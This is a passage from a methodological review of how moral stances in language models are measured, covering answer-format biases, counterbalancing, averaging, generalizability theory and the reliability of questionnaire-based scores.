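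That argument works for a pull towards high numbers or towards the first option. A model that always answered 7 would average 4, the midpoint, across the four numbered versions. But the argument fails for a habit of agreeing, because the versions change only the instructions and not the statement, and agreeing with any of the nine statements counts as more utilitarian. A model that agrees with everything would get a high score under every version.

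In the published scores, most models endorsed impartial beneficence more than people did and instrumental harm less. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, for instance, averaged 6.14 on beneficence and 2.42 on harm, against 3.65 and 3.31 for people. A habit of agreeing would raise both scores, so it cannot by itself explain why the model scored higher than people on one scale and lower on the other. It could still explain part of the high beneficence score, and it would distort a comparison with a model that agrees less readily. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, scored above people on both scales, a result that either a habit of agreeing or a real utilitarian leaning would produce.

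Marraffini and colleagues also discarded five of the 30 average scores because the answers behind them varied too much. They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram. A model that always answered 7 would probably fail this test, because 7 would sometimes mean strong agreement and sometimes strong disagreement, but a model that always agreed would pass because its answers wouldn't vary.

*MAEBE* (2025), a study of groups of models answering together, extends the benchmark with questions that reverse both the statement and the scale. This separates a habit of agreeing from a response to the moral content, but only if the reversed statement is a true opposite. Elkins and Chun's "should" and "should not" were not true opposites.

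### Separating stance from answer format

Huang provides the most detailed test of these ideas on moral questions. The study uses 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing some people for others. In each, one option follows a cost–benefit calculation and the other follows a moral rule. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model reasons before it answers, and made 1,353,104 calls at temperature 1. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

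Huang first estimates each model's stance by asking it to rate how acceptable a course of action is, rather than to choose between two answers. The question has 24 versions, one for each combination of two number scales, three wordings, two scale directions and the two courses of action. The stance $\theta$ is the average rating of the cost–benefit course minus that of the rule-following course, on a scale from −1 to 1. The subtraction cancels any tendency to rate everything as acceptable. The Greatest Good Benchmark does not remove a similar tendency.

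Ratings can also be biased, so Huang measured how much the stance varied between equivalent versions. The standard deviation was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration. The stances covered at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 units in every configuration, so the ratings separate the dilemmas well.

The yes-or-no questions ask whether the model approves of the cost–benefit course or whether it opposes it. Let $p_+$ be the probability of an answer in favour of that course when "yes" expresses it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Huang calculates

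$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the stance and $b$ estimates the bias. A model that approves 80% of the time and opposes 20% of the time has $p_+ = p_- = 0.8$, so $z = 0.6$ and $b = 0$. A model that always says "no" has $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, so $z = 0$ and $b = -1$.

A bias towards "no" could be a pull towards the word or towards its place on the page. Huang therefore asks each question with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first, and splits the bias in the yes-first version exactly:

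$$b_{\text{yes first}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}})}_{\text{word}}$$

"Yes" is still both a word and a verdict, so another set of questions has the model answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Huang combines both letter meanings with both printed orders and both verbs, "approve" and "oppose", which gives eight versions. Balancing letter, order and verb leaves verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative verdict whatever the question. The table shows results for some configurations. In the first two columns, negative values mean a pull towards "no", and in the third they mean a pull towards the option printed last.

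| Configuration | Yes-first bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
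| GPT-5.6-Luna, high reasoning | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time when "yes" came first, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. Most of this was a pull towards the word "no", and the rest was a pull towards the second option. When "no" came first, the two pulls opposed each other and the bias weakened to about −0.5. Huang could use only 43% of the planned blocks of questions for this configuration, because many answers did not fit the format, so the direction of the bias is more certain than its size.

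GPT-5.6-Luna seems almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions. When answering with letters, however, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, while a model that treated "approve" and "oppose" as opposites would give it half the time. Huang concludes that Luna would score among the best models on the usual test of flipping the question, which would miss its largest bias.

The two results for Luna need explaining, because a preference for affirming should also make a model say "yes" more often. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this effect, or Luna may affirm more readily when the answer is a letter. A follow-up experiment does not clearly support either explanation, but it shows that the wording of the questions matters. When Huang replaced the swap of "approve" for "oppose" with a fully rewritten question about the opposite course of action, Luna's verdict attachment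 fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero, and its word bias went from −0.03 to −0.29. The large verdict attachment is therefore specific to Luna's answers to one pair of verbs and does not extend to yes-or-no questions in general.

Averaging can remove a bias without detecting it. Verdict attachment favours the cost–benefit course when the question uses "approve" and the rule when it uses "oppose", so averaging over both verbs cancels it, at least to a first approximation. If every question asks whether the model approves, the bias remains even when a researcher averages over letters and printed orders and balances everything else visible in the answer format.

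After a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 model configurations still had at least one bias distinguishable from zero. These estimates rest on only 18 dilemmas, and in simulations Huang's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. The large biases are big enough to be credible despite this, but the small ones are doubtful.

Huang's third method replaces the fixed answer format with free text. The model writes in its own words what it would do, and two other models separately classify the decision. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they never put the same answer on opposite sides. Across configurations, the stances from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with those from the ratings, and they correlated equally well with those from the balanced yes-or-no questions.

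This agreement is good evidence that a balanced average can order dilemmas within one model. Huang calculated each correlation across dilemmas within a configuration, so the result, like the correlations in the 2023 survey, provides little evidence about how models compare. The agreement is also only between ways of asking about 18 well-known dilemmas whose stories never changed.

### Averaging probabilities

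The additive model has a flaw, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Huang fits a more realistic one, in which a flip pair moves the stance by equal amounts in opposite directions before the model turns it into a choice:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The offset $m$ is how far the form of the question shifts the stance. The width $s$ describes how gradually the choice changes around a tie, so a small $s$ means a decisive model.

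With a stance of 0.2, an offset of 0.4 and a width of 0.1, one form gives $\sigma(6) = 0.998$ and the other gives $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, for an average of 0.56. A form with no offset would give $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. Averaging the probabilities turns a clear preference into near-indifference even though the offsets are symmetric, because the positive offset can raise the probability only slightly above 0.88, while the negative offset lowers it to 0.119. The next table repeats the calculation for other stances.

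| Stance | Favourable form | Unfavourable form | Average | No offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Stances of 0.1 and 0.2 become hard to tell apart, because with 30 runs of each form their averages differ by only about one standard error. The distortion is smaller in models that hedge. With a width of 0.4 instead of 0.1, a stance of 0.2 gives an average of 0.60, close to the 0.62 it would give without an offset. In Huang's fits, the width ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every model ran at the same temperature.

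Averaging the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, instead of the probabilities can fix this. The two forms in the example have log-odds of 6 and −2. Their mean is 2, which converts back to a probability of 0.88. The fix requires symmetric offsets and good estimates of extreme probabilities. Ten runs of the first form would all give the same answer in about 98% of cases, and the estimated log-odds would then be infinite.

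In this model, the average always rises with the stance, so it ranks a single language model's dilemmas correctly as long as they all have the same offset and width. Comparing language models is riskier because their offsets and widths differ. For example, a language model with a stance of 0.1 and an offset of 0.1 averages 0.69, while one with a stronger stance of 0.2 and an offset of 0.4 averages only 0.56.

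Even within one model, the offset may vary between dilemmas. Huang fitted Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the original dilemmas and used the fit to predict its answers to ten new ones. The predicted average word bias, −0.44, was close to the observed −0.49, but the predicted and observed biases for individual dilemmas correlated at only 0.20. Errors in the estimated stances could partly explain the weak correlation, but it gives little support to the assumption of one fixed offset.

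Decisiveness alone can also change how models compare. In the ratings, GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning averaged 0.32 over the 18 dilemmas and Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning averaged 0.03, so the GPT model leans much further towards cost–benefit reasoning. In the balanced questions with letters, the two scored 0.30 and 0.35. Both models lean towards the cost–benefit course on 13 of the 18 dilemmas, and a forced choice mostly records the direction of a lean, whereas a rating also records its size. Opus 5 leans only slightly on many of those dilemmas, but it is so decisive that a slight lean produces nearly the same choice every time.

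The choice of dilemmas also matters, because when a stance is far from zero, both forms give the same answer and the offset does not show. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had almost no bias in its yes-or-no answers, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close to a tie for it. In Huang's fit, the small bias came from two large offsets in opposite directions. Stable answers to clear cases are therefore weak evidence that the same templates will work on hard ones.

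### Fixed answers and indifference

In the extreme case, a model gives the same letter whichever action that letter stands for, so its balanced average is exactly 0.5. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) call this position lock in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, asking each dilemma 20 times with the labels in one arrangement and 20 times with them swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times and so scored 0.50. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels were swapped, and chose the same action 93% of the time.

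Researchers disagree about what such a lock means. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of whether models have consistent preferences, treats it as a way of expressing indifference when the question does not allow a tie. On that view, 0.5 is the right score. When choosing between a car and a sum of money, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders, but it consistently chose the car when the sum was smaller. Averaging over both orders also made many models' preferences fit a mathematical model of utility much better. That improvement does not show that the models were indifferent, because averaging would cancel a meaningless bias towards "A" just as well.

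Won and colleagues regard the lock as a failed measurement because it depends on how they ran the model. Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line program, on 39% through a direct connection and on 22% with reasoning switched on. The averages' distance from 0.5, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the direct connection and stayed about the same with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on every dilemma without reasoning and on 22% with it. Won and colleagues do not claim that the later answers show the models' true values. But a different connection should not have turned so many locked answers into preferences if those answers had expressed a settled indifference.

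Huang's formula explains both findings. A decisive model gives the same letter in both orders whenever its stance is smaller than the offset. The lock therefore shows that the preference is weaker than the pull of the letter, but not that it is zero. Lowering the sum of money strengthens the preference for the car until it exceeds the pull, and a different connection or more reasoning may weaken the pull.

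Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas beside every average. Question-form consistency, the measure from the 2023 survey, serves a similar purpose. The share of locked dilemmas needs a baseline, because an indifferent model giving 20 answers per order would have the same majority letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas by chance. Opus 4.8's 11 locked dilemmas out of 18 are clearly more than chance would usually produce, but Claude Sonnet 5's 9 out of 18 are not.

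## How reliable is the average, and how many templates does it need?

A moral score can look highly reliable when a researcher repeats one prompt but prove unreliable when the template changes. The number of templates an average needs depends on what the score is for. Averaging over a few balanced templates can be enough to rank dilemmas well within one model, but ranking models is likely to take more templates and more dilemmas.

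### Three kinds of reliability

The three kinds of agreement that Lin distinguishes have standard names. Agreement between repeats of the same test is test–retest reliability. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), unannounced updates, sampling and rounding differences can all lower a language model's test–retest reliability. Agreement between differently worded versions of a test is parallel-forms reliability. Agreement between different questions about one trait, such as several dilemmas about honesty, is internal consistency.

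Template averaging needs parallel-forms reliability, meaning that the average should come out much the same with another, equally suitable set of templates. Test–retest reliability doesn't measure this, because the template stays fixed, and neither does internal consistency if every question uses the same template. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, the two halves of a questionnaire agreed at 0.93 or higher and repeated runs correlated at 0.965 or higher, but neither figure compares one template with another.

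Jung, Lutz and colleagues came closer to a parallel-forms test in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people what matters to them in judging right and wrong, along with tests of sexism and racism. The models' answers were acceptably consistent when the researchers rephrased the items or changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?", but much less consistent when they reversed the order of the answer options.

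Jung and colleagues measured the share of answers that stayed the same, which is not a reliability coefficient. If every model gave the same answer to every question, no answer would change, but the scores would not distinguish between models. *Knowing But Not Doing* reports that scores varied across its five prompt versions by 9.3% of their mean on a values questionnaire and by 2.5% on decisions in concrete scenarios. These figures have a similar limitation, because whether 9.3% is a lot depends on how much the models differ from one another.

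### What averaging adds

Suppose the scores from one template have a reliability of $\rho_1$. Averaging $k$ equally good templates with independent errors leaves the true differences alone and divides the error variance by $k$. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

If one template has a reliability of 0.40, the average of six has a reliability of 2.4/3 = 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes 14 templates, and reaching 0.95 takes 29. Templates that share errors, such as close paraphrases, raise reliability less than the formula predicts.

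Reliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the two reliabilities. Lin gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40. Even if the trait perfectly determines a perfectly measured criterion, the correlation will be only $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63. With six templates and a reliability of 0.80, the ceiling rises to 0.89. If the criterion itself has a reliability of 0.50, the ceilings fall to 0.45 and 0.63. A weak correlation between moral scores and behaviour may therefore mean only that the researcher used too few templates. Errors that both measures share, such as a habit of answering "no", can push the correlation above the ceiling.

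The formula also helps interpret a test–retest study of moral judgements. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) had six models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 90 short vignettes. The behaviour in each vignette violates one of six moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty or sanctity. The researchers ran the whole set five times within five hours, in a different order each time.

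A single round had a reliability of 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least stable model, and 0.77 for GPT-4, the most stable. The average of five rounds had reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.94, which is what the Spearman–Brown formula gives. Oliver and colleagues call these higher values "parallel-forms" consistency, but the wording never changed, so they are evidence of test–retest reliability. The opening instructions also told the models that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made the ratings more stable.

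Reliability was much lower for some foundations than the overall figures suggest. Gemini's ratings of the loyalty vignettes had a reliability of 0.05 for one round and about 0.2 for five, compared with 0.60 and 0.88 for sanctity. A low coefficient can mean that the ratings changed between rounds, or that the vignettes all received similar ratings, which leaves few differences to reproduce.

### Separating the sources of error

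The Spearman–Brown formula treats all error as one quantity. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates error by source, so a researcher can see whether more templates or more runs would help.

The researcher begins by choosing the object of measurement, the thing the scores should tell apart. Suppose it is models, and each model rates how acceptable one action is on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher then names the facets, which are the conditions of measurement that could have been different. Here they are templates and runs. If every model answers in every template, the rating by model $m$ in run $r$ of template $t$ is

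$$X_{mtr} = \mu + a_m + b_t + (ab)_{mt} + e_{mtr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $a_m$ is how far model $m$'s typical rating lies from it. The template effect $b_t$ raises or lowers every model's rating by the same amount. The interaction $(ab)_{mt}$ is the extra effect of a template on one particular model, and $e_{mtr}$ is the variation between runs.

Each term has a variance, called a variance component. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates these components. Differences between runs of the same prompt give the run component, and changes in the gaps between models from one template to the next give the interaction. Take these invented values:

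- models, $\sigma_m^2 = 0.04$
- templates, $\sigma_t^2 = 0.02$
- model-by-template interaction, $\sigma_{mt}^2 = 0.06$
- runs, $\sigma_r^2 = 0.06$

A decision study, or D-study, then uses the components to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. For $n_t$ templates with $n_r$ runs each, the relative coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mt}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{n_t n_r}}$$

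This coefficient suits rankings in which every model answers the same templates. It leaves out $\sigma_t^2$ because a template effect that is equal for all models cannot change their order. The absolute coefficient, $\Phi$, adds $\sigma_t^2/n_t$ to the denominator. It applies when the level of the score matters, such as when comparing scores from different sets of templates or using a cut-off like the 0.75 that Scherrer and colleagues required for a strong preference.

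One template and one run give $G$ = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06 + 0.06) = 0.25. The table compares this with other designs.

| Design | Answers per model | Relative, $G$ | Absolute, $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 1 run | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 template, 6 runs | 6 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 6 templates, 1 run each | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 12 templates, 1 run each | 12 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 6 templates, 6 runs each | 36 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

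The average of six answers is far more reliable when they come from six templates than from one. More runs of a single template can never raise $G$ above 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.40, because they don't reduce the interaction variance. Twelve templates with one run each give a slightly higher $G$ than six templates with six runs each, with a third as many answers.

A researcher who only checks repeatability would miss the problem. Averages from two sets of six runs on one template would have a test–retest reliability of (0.04 + 0.06)/(0.04 + 0.06 + 0.01) = 0.91. The template's effect on each model is the same both times, so the interaction between template and model counts as a stable difference between models. Yet six runs of one template have a $G$ of only 0.36 for generalizing to other templates.

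The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If the variance between models were 0.01 instead of 0.04, six templates with one run each would give 0.33 instead of 0.67, even though the errors would be the same. The same effect appears in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), where several raters scored models on a number of qualities. Safety calibration had a coefficient of 0.60, the only one below 0.80. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on it, and the raters did not disagree about it unusually often.

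### When dilemmas are the object

To compare dilemmas within one model, the researcher puts dilemmas where the models were:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{dt}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{n_t n_r}}$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between dilemmas, and $\sigma_{dt}^2$ is the variance that arises when templates favour an action more in some dilemmas than in others. If a template raises all of one model's ratings equally, that shift does not count as error here, although it would in a ranking of models.

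Huang calculated this kind of coefficient for the acceptability ratings of 18 dilemmas. For a single randomly chosen form of the rating question, the coefficient ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across the 23 model configurations. If the forms' errors are independent, averaging four forms would raise even the lowest figure to about 0.94. Extra runs would improve reliability less, because repeated runs of the same question gave identical answers in 40% of cases, even at temperature 1.

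These figures are high partly because the dilemmas were spread widely over the scale, so modest errors rarely changed their order. More closely matched dilemmas would give lower coefficients. Yes-or-no questions probably would too, since they had much larger biases than the ratings in several configurations.

Averages can be reliable even when individual ratings are noisy, if the items differ enough. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated how moral various items were on a scale from −10 to 10, rating each item several times alongside different items. On one of the two sets of items, one model's repeated ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The reliability of its item averages was still 0.99, so the items must have differed from one another by far more than the noise in those averages.

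More templates make the score of each tested dilemma more precise, but they reveal nothing about dilemmas that the researcher left out. This matters when a researcher treats a ranking of models as a ranking of their general moral tendencies. In the worked example, the models rated only one action, so the variance of 0.04 mixes general differences between models with differences specific to that dilemma. Suppose the general part is 0.01 and the specific part is 0.03. Suppose also that half of the 0.06 for the model-by-template interaction is the same on every dilemma. With $D$ dilemmas, $T$ templates and one run of each combination, the coefficient for the general differences is

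$$G = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + \dfrac{0.03}{D} + \dfrac{0.03}{T} + \dfrac{0.09}{DT}}$$

Using 60 templates on one dilemma gives a reliability coefficient of 0.24, and so does using one template on 60 dilemmas. Using six templates on each of ten dilemmas also takes 60 answers but gives 0.51. With only one dilemma, the coefficient can't exceed 0.25, no matter how many templates are used.

The choice of dilemmas also affects the level of the scores. When Sauter and Schirmer gave people ambiguous dilemmas, answers varied more than twice as much between dilemmas as between participants (standard deviations of 1.25 and 0.55 in log-odds). A result such as "this model breaks the rule 40% of the time" therefore depends heavily on which dilemmas the researcher included.

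### Simulated and real studies

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial for applied linguists, works through an example with simulated data. Three simulated language models each score 120 written requests by learners of English, five times with each of four prompts. The example measures the learners' texts, and the models are the raters. For a single model and prompt, agreement between runs is 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 when other prompts and models count as equally acceptable. Running the same model and prompt five times raises the coefficient only to 0.78. Four prompts with one model give 0.84, and two prompts with each of two models give 0.88.

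Because Kishore chose the variances, the example cannot show how large these errors are in practice. It does show that runs can agree excellently while generalizability is mediocre. A variance estimated from only a few prompts is also imprecise. The estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten checked paraphrases to stabilize this estimate.

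Real G-studies have given mixed results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed several tests of language models, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated overall score, and the three terms involving prompts accounted for 2.7%. When the number of calls was limited, asking every question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design based on a D-study.

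Messing also showed that more questions can't fix error caused by the prompt. Messing used language models to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people usually make the comparisons. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the target only 78% of the time in samples of 2,000 comparisons. Larger samples narrowed the interval around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

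Moral surveys may need more than one template, even though the prompt had only a small effect on MMLU. MMLU questions have correct answers, and the models got about 84% of them right. Wording matters more when a model is close to a tie between answers, as it often is on contested dilemmas.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that manage calls to a model, for instance by splitting up a task. With models as the object of measurement, the reliability coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Six models are too few to tell whether the combined score is nearly useless or very reliable. A moral ranking of a similar number of models would probably be about as uncertain, however many times each model answered.

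Other researchers have used language models as raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found that two human raters scored Chinese essays more reliably overall than seven models did. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the quality of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the measured error, so averaging over more of either would have left most of the error in place.

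None of these studies estimates how many templates a moral ranking of models needs. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) measured how unstable a model's answers are, using random samples of 4 to 128 prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The estimates levelled off by 16 prompts for five of the six kinds of variation. This is a useful guide to measuring the spread between prompts, but an average over 16 templates may still not separate two models, because that also depends on how far apart the models are.

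### Which wordings belong in the population

A generalizability coefficient describes how well scores carry over to a population of acceptable wordings, so the researcher has to define that population. Kishore argues that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Including such paraphrases inflates the error, and using near-identical ones hides it. Kishore advises fixing the rubric, varying only what is irrelevant to it, and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent.

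It is harder to decide whether the answer format should vary. Messing requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same format, because changing it may change what the test measures, but Kishore lists the output format among the features that should vary. Under Messing's rule, the three templates in Scherrer and colleagues' survey would not be samples from one population, because the expected answer is a letter in one, a copied action in another, and a yes or no in the third.

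Messing's own MMLU analysis shows how much this decision can affect the result. A fifth prompt didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many responses ran out of space before giving an answer. Messing excluded that prompt, which is reasonable because its low scores came from cut-off answers, not a lack of knowledge. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance involving prompts to 70%.

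Gringras found that changing identical items from multiple choice to open-ended questions moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most benchmarks, and not always in the same direction. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the open-ended answers. Researchers can keep the format fixed if they only claim to measure how a model answers multiple-choice questions. To claim they have measured a moral disposition, they need evidence from several formats, because a disposition should still show when the model has no options to choose from.

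The researcher must also decide whether the chosen templates are a sample or the whole population. In the worked example, six templates with one run each give a $G$ of 0.67 if they are a sample of all similar templates. If the researcher cares only about those six, the average interaction becomes part of what the score is meant to measure, and the coefficient rises to (0.04 + 0.01)/(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.83. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one supports claims about untested wordings.

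### How much each wording should count

Scherrer and colleagues let the analyst choose the weights in the marginal action likelihood, and they weighted all six forms equally. Suppose one model chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 when it answers with a letter, 0.6 when it copies out an action and 0.3 when it answers yes or no, while another model chooses it with probability 0.55 in every format.

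| Weights (letter, copy, yes or no) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Giving yes-or-no questions more weight reverses both the first model's apparent preference and the ranking of the two models, even though neither model's answers have changed. By choosing the weights, an analyst could give the first model any score from 0.3 to 0.9.

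Even with equal weights, the average depends on how many templates of each kind the researcher happens to write. Adding seven more yes-or-no templates that behave like the original would lower the first model's plain average from 0.60 to 0.39. A researcher can prevent this by averaging within each format before averaging across formats.

Unequal weights also make an average less reliable. If template errors are independent and equally large, a weighted average has the same template error as a plain average of $1/\sum w_i^2$ templates, where $w_i$ is the weight of template $i$. With half the weight on one template and a tenth on each of five others, the weighted average is only as reliable as a plain average of about 3.3 templates.

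A researcher who wants to know what advice users receive could instead weight each wording by how often people use it. Survey templates may be a poor starting point for this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that deployed systems can give moral guidance as free-form advice, with the verdict before or after the explanation. Weighting by real use might give lettered options almost no weight. Asking language models for clear versions of a prompt, as *Knowing But Not Doing* does, doesn't solve this, because users' questions are often unclear.

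Real questions also differ in more than wording. People who ask "Am I wrong to leave?" may be in different circumstances from those who ask "Should I stay?", so different answers may be appropriate. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to put the same dilemma into each phrasing and weight the results by how often people use that phrasing.

Weights based on real use can also undo the balancing that cancels response bias. Suppose a model is biased towards answering "no", and users ask whether to act nine times as often as they ask whether to refrain. An average weighted by use keeps most of that bias. This is correct for a study of advice, because users receive those answers, but the bias is an error in a study of moral disposition, which needs to give the two questions equal weight.

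## Can a score be reliable without measuring a moral trait?

A score can be very reliable without measuring any moral trait. Reliability coefficients rise whenever answers vary together, and a response bias can cause that as easily as a moral trait can. This problem is most serious when researchers rank models, because they can mistake differences in bias for differences in values.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

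The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with $k$ items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the total varies only as much as the items' variances add up to, and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha rises towards 1.

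When all items have the same variance, the Spearman–Brown formula gives alpha if the mean correlation between items replaces the reliability of one template. With a mean correlation of 0.3, alpha is 0.81 for 10 items and 0.90 for 20.

Alpha does not show why the items vary together. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, a guide for researchers, calls internal consistency necessary but not sufficient for showing that a test measures a single trait. Even a test that does measure a single trait may measure the wrong one. For example, if respondents differ only in how readily they agree with statements, their answers will still be consistent from item to item. Alpha also rises when items nearly repeat each other, and paraphrased templates overlap by design. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* proposes a correction for this effect.

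Alpha also requires a sample of respondents, and it is unclear what counts as a respondent when testing language models. Jung and colleagues left alpha out of their study for this reason. Other researchers have either had one model play many people or treated each model as one respondent, and these two approaches lead to different conclusions.

### Consistent answers from simulated people

The main evidence for such tests comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023). They gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each prompt told the model to answer in line with one of 50 short biographies. Combining the biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the answer scale produced 1,250 simulated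 respondents per model.

The best models answered very consistently. Across the five traits, GPT-4o's alphas ranged from 0.95 to 0.97. Llama 2 70B's ranged from −0.63 to 0.07 before it was tuned to follow instructions and from 0.81 to 0.93 afterwards. Different coefficients can also give conflicting results. On conscientiousness, the untuned PaLM 62B had an alpha of −0.55 but a McDonald's omega of 1.00. Omega is a coefficient based on factor analysis.

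Besides checking consistency, Serapio-García and colleagues gave the models a second, 44-item personality questionnaire. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, and scores for different traits at 0.42. In the larger tuned models, personality scores were also related to scores on tests of emotion, aggression, values and creativity, mostly as they are in people. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

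The tuned models must have responded to the items' content, because a habit of agreeing cannot explain these results. For each trait, 40–60% of the IPIP-NEO's items are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. A respondent who agreed with everything would score near the middle of the scale, and this habit would lower alpha.

However, the respondents were characters, so the high alphas show that GPT-4o portrays each character consistently. An actor could play 1,250 people consistently without revealing much about the actor. A later experiment, in which four models wrote social media posts, has the same limitation. The models' test scores correlated at 0.67 with the personality that software detected in their posts, compared with 0.38 in studies of people. But the prompts had told the models which personality to portray, such as an extremely introverted one, and both the test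 answers and the posts followed that instruction.

*MindShift* (2025) relies on similar evidence. It concludes that the MMPI, a clinical personality test, is valid for language models because their scores moved in the direction the prompts pushed them and the alphas were high. Neither result shows what a model is like without such a prompt.

### Separating a trait from a bias

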